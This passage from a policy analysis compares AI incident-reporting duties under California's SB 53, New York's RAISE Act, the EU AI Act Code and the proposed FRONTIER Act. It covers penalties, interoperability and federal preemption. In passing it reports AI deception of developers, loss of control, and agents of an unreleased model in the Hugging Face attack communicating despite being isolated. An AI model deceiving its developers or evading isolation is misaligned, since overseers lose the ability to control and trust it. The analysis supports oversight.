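Both states require annual summaries. From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must produce a similar report from 1 January 2028, and must add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Both offices must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few frontier developers, anonymity will be difficult.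 If there is only one incident in a year and newspapers have covered it, the office would have to omit almost all the detail to keep readers from recognising it. The Code's incident commitment doesn't provide for a public summary.

Both state offices must review developers' reports, but neither statute requires them to reply, investigate or warn anyone. Cal OES takes submissions from developers and the public through a confidential portal, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In August 2026 Snow said that the centre was still establishing its operating procedures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that decisions about how to sort incident information will help shape how California manages AI risk for years.

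California may soon expand its incident reporting rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that would do this and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

### Penalties for not reporting

California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). In New York, too, the attorney general brings the case, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation.

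Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A state penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one. The European fine is for breaching the Act, though, and the Code is voluntary. A signatory that reported a death on the twelfth day would have missed the Code's deadline, but the Commission would presumably still have to show that the delay was "undue".

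The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed the factory death would break both states' laws without risking a fine under them. It could still be sued over the death under ordinary law. In the EU, the same company could be fined up to €15 million, however small its turnover.

### Reports received so far

California has not published the number of incident reports it has received. At the August 2026 hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any. He answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. He acknowledged that the state knew of the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 (Mission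 Local, 2026), and she thought the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful than the reports the law requires.

An empty portal would not prove that companies were breaking the law, because the definition is so narrow that there may have been nothing to report. In Europe, the only publicly known formal reports are the one or two from OpenAI. New York's reporting duty has not yet begun. The first official count should come from California, where Cal OES's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

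## Whether the definitions should be made interoperable

People who ask for interoperable incident rules may want any of four different things:

- one definition of a reportable incident, which every jurisdiction adopts
- recognition, where one government accepts compliance with another's rules
- a common form, which every authority accepts while keeping its own threshold for when a report is due
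- sharing, where the authority that receives a report passes it to the others

Each of these can be adopted without the others. Regulators could share reports even if their definitions were completely different. A common definition also wouldn't stop two regulators from each requiring a developer to file, which is roughly the situation in California and New York now. Both states' laws include a form of recognition, but only for federal rules.

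### How the federal equivalence clauses work

A federal equivalence clause lets a developer meet a state's reporting duty by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* finds the same basic procedure in California, New York and Illinois:

1. The state office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
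2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. Compliance with the federal standard then counts as compliance with the state duty, and a breach of the federal standard is a breach of state law.

Because a guidance document qualifies, a developer could opt into federal guidance that no federal agency can enforce and still owe California a penalty for missing a deadline in it. That seems sensible, since otherwise the developer could replace a binding state rule with a voluntary federal one.

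Neither office has to designate a federal standard, and each must withdraw its designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions. The two offices could also decide differently. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline would match California's ordinary deadline but allow five times as long as New York's, so a developer might be able to rely on it in California and still have to file separately in New York.

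Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*, a developer using the federal route must send each incident report to New York at the same time as to the federal authorities. The California text that Counsel Stack reproduces has no such requirement, so Cal OES might stop receiving reports from any developer that chose the federal route, and its annual summary could then miss those incidents. New York's version seems clearly better, since it requires only an extra email from the developer.

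The clauses have little effect for now, because Congress has not enacted a framework for the states to designate. Morrison Foerster also sees them as a "safety valve". If Congress legislates without mentioning state law, a court will be less likely to find that the federal law implicitly displaces a state law that already accommodates it.

The clauses mention only federal standards, so reporting a death to the AI Office on time under the EU's Code of Practice does not count towards a developer's duties in California or New York. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law adopted neither idea. A company's agreement with an agency does not qualify because it is not a law, a regulation or guidance.

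California had a good reason to leave the Code out, since a developer could comply with it fully without ever reporting dangerous deception that harmed nobody. New York would also have reason to object to the 10 days the Code allows for reporting a death.

### What the industry has asked for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made an early version of the industry's complaint in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). It warned that companies might face "a medley of compliance burdens" and listed the differences between the two states. New York's bill then had a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California; a threshold of 100 casualties, compared with 50; and penalties of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million.

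That comparison describes the RAISE Act before its amendment in March 2026. The casualty thresholds are now the same and the penalties are much closer, so the main difference left from CCIA's list is the deadline. But in November 2026 CCIA was still arguing for a single national set of rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Anthropic has proposed a transparency framework that "could be applied at the federal, state, or international level". This is the closest any large developer has come to proposing a single text for every jurisdiction, but it may not help much in making incident definitions interoperable. In their CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta find that incident reporting is among the measures that don't necessarily appear in Anthropic's framework.

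The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is more concerned with precision than with uniformity. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for definitions specific enough for companies to apply consistently, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm. If the criteria are vague, each company will interpret them differently and the reports will not be comparable. The disagreement over what OpenAI should have reported in Europe suggests that this is a real problem, and adopting the same vague definition in all three jurisdictions would not solve it.

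The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels because it thinks a broad mandatory trigger would make useful reports hard to find and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has led to concrete security improvements. But so far the six member companies have shared information only with each other, not with Hugging Face or any government.

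### How much work the developers duplicate

Very few companies would save anything from interoperable rules. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. About 15 more were between that threshold and the EU's lower one. The number above 10^26 is almost certainly higher now. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has a top tier for the very largest developers, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that that tier would include roughly five companies.

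A company also does most of the work of reporting an incident only once, however many regulators it reports to. Anthropic's search of its test logs, for example, would have been the same for one regulator or for four.

Separate definitions multiply the legal analysis. In the first days of an incident, lawyers must decide whether the same incomplete facts meet the definitions of "serious incident" and "critical safety incident", work out when each reporting period began, and make sure that the company doesn't give two governments inconsistent accounts. This is a nuisance for OpenAI but might be a serious distraction for a frontier developer with 60 staff.

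A company can reduce this work without waiting for any government by adopting an internal definition that includes everything on any of the lists, and reporting to all three jurisdictions whenever an event meets it. But the states' exemptions from public records laws protect reports of *critical safety incidents*. If a company reports something that turns out not to be one, someone could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, so cautious lawyers would probably advise against filing.

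The compliance savings are small, so they are a weak reason to rewrite three laws. Comparable reports would be more valuable to the regulators, who will each see only a few incidents a year and need to know whether someone else has already seen the same failure.

### A common form with local thresholds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident include the harm, the people affected and the model involved. Governments can use the same criteria while keeping their own laws on which incidents companies must report. The idea has some support outside the OECD. The Future Society (2026) describes closed-door sessions at its 2025 Athens Roundtable that aimed to build on the OECD's incident work.

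A common form for all three authorities would be easy to design for frontier models. The EU's initial report would supply most of what the states require, and a developer would need to add only a short annex stating why the event qualifies under state law and whether it involved internal use of a model.

New York and California could probably accept the European template, with the annex attached, without new legislation. Both state laws require the responsible office to set up a reporting mechanism that "includes" four items, and neither forbids extra fields. The states would have to make the additional fields optional unless they found authority to require them. Because the EU's deadlines are mostly longer than New York's, developers would often submit an incomplete form to New York and finish it later for the EU.

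A common form would not require developers to report incidents that fall below a local threshold. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the AI Office may receive a standardised report and Cal OES may receive none.

### The case against a single definition

The EU and the states aim to protect people from different things. European law treats an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations as a serious incident, while the states' laws focus on catastrophe. CSIS finds broad agreement on the methods for governing frontier models (safety frameworks, transparency, risk assessment and mitigation) but disagreement over what to govern. Caroli and Mehta attribute the agreement to overlapping groups of people rather than to American states copying Europe. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, for example, supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired the working group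 on technical risk mitigation for the EU Code. If the same experts and companies took part on both sides and the definitions still differ this much, the difference is probably a political choice rather than an oversight that a drafting committee could fix.

The difference in aims is a good argument against fully aligning the definitions, but not against aligning them where the aims overlap. The EU and California are both concerned with stolen model weights and loss of control. They could define those two reporting triggers the same way and leave discrimination to the EU's rules.

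A single definition might also be a weak one. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards the same narrower text. New York's change shows what can be lost, because its original definition would probably have covered the theft of weights before anybody was injured. Companies would have a strong incentive to push for the narrowest existing definition as the common one.

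By contrast, the FRONTIER Act suggests that governments can align on a stricter rule when a recent incident has shown them what the weaker one misses. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the Act's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The sponsors also shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. They introduced the bill in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, and it would be risky to rely on such an incident each time.

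Others see value in the variation. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that could inform federal policy. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If he is right, a list of reportable incidents would presumably fall out of date too, and one agreed between three governments would be harder to correct than any of the present lists.

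The present rules offer only a limited test of different definitions. The two state definitions are almost identical, so comparing California with New York will provide some evidence about deadlines but very little about triggers. A comparison with Europe could provide more, but the reports are confidential, so only regulators can see which incidents the wider European definition covers.

Researchers haven't settled on a definition that governments could adopt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition based on effects, covering both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, but explicitly doesn't offer it as ideal. The paper lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeat failures, discovering new risks and pricing insurance. The best definition depends on who will read the reports, because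 an insurer mostly needs to know about losses, while someone looking for new risks would also want to know about near misses.

Even an agreed term can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

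Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to making SB 53 the national standard because Congress may take years to amend an outdated definition, even when everybody agrees on the change. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update definitions more easily. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report. It also criticises SB 53 for lacking systematic verification, minimum standards and emergency powers.

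Companies can't fully plan around a definition that an agency can change, which conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's preference for precise triggers. The agency could also use this power to narrow the definition. These are reasons to require public consultation before a change, and perhaps to forbid the agency from narrowing the definition below a minimum set in the statute. They don't seem strong enough to justify freezing the list, given how poorly the 2025 definitions fitted the incidents of 2026.

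Aligning the three laws would also leave a gap they share. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting on open models and AI agents as well. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Models small enough to run that way were probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. California "encourages" developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models, but doesn't require it.

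### What the regulators can do on their own

New York has the most freedom to move closer to Europe without a new statute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* gives the New York office power to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to require something like the EU's final report, which includes an analysis of causes. It could probably also explain what "loss of control" means. But it would have a weaker legal basis for removing the requirement of death or injury from the definition, because the legislature put that requirement in the Act.

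California's incident reporting section mentions regulations only for designating federal standards, so larger changes will probably have to come from the legislature. In November 2026, the Governor of California recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and letting the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. If California adopts the expansion and New York doesn't follow, the two states' definitions will diverge again.

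The states also have different powers to pass on the reports they receive. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, taking into account the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. The Act doesn't restrict the phrase to American entities, so it arguably includes the AI Office, though nobody has tested that reading. In California, Cal OES may send reports only to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That list doesn't mention foreign governments, and "state agencies" most naturally means California's own. On that reading, Cal OES couldn't send a report to the EU or even to New York.

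Sharing information from Europe with American states would face a different obstacle. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission. An American state would presumably need to negotiate one.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because its AI office is part of its financial regulator. Narayan is concerned about risks that appear before a model is released. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an unreleased research model, and they found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Large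 developers must also send New York summaries of the risks of internal use, and New York may share these too, so other states could learn about unreleased models before an incident.

The platform would solve the technical problem of sharing reports, but a legal problem would remain. New York can exempt the reports it sends from its own public records law, but it can't control the law of the state that receives them, so a cautious office would ask for assurances first. Even so, sharing looks like the most useful of the four kinds of interoperability to pursue now, because it gets an early warning to more governments without requiring them to agree on what an incident is.

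### Federal preemption

Congress could settle the differences between the states by overriding their laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

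The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary also lists existing laws the bill would override, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would report to the Department of Commerce instead.

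The bill's triggers would be an improvement over those in both states' laws, but the Canary Institute commentary raises two problems. The bill gives Commerce no power to investigate, so the department would depend on what developers volunteered. It also doesn't make its preemption of state rules conditional on the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the preemption could survive, and developers would have no duty to report to anyone in the United States.

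Trahan's summary of 19 November proposes a milder version, "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For stolen weights, the FRONTIER Act's trigger would override New York's present definition, while a stricter definition of the kind California is considering might remain in force.

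None of this is close to becoming law. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws through an executive order and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, but neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to preempt state law. Unless a court or Congress intervenes in the next few weeks, New York's reporting duty will begin on 1 January.
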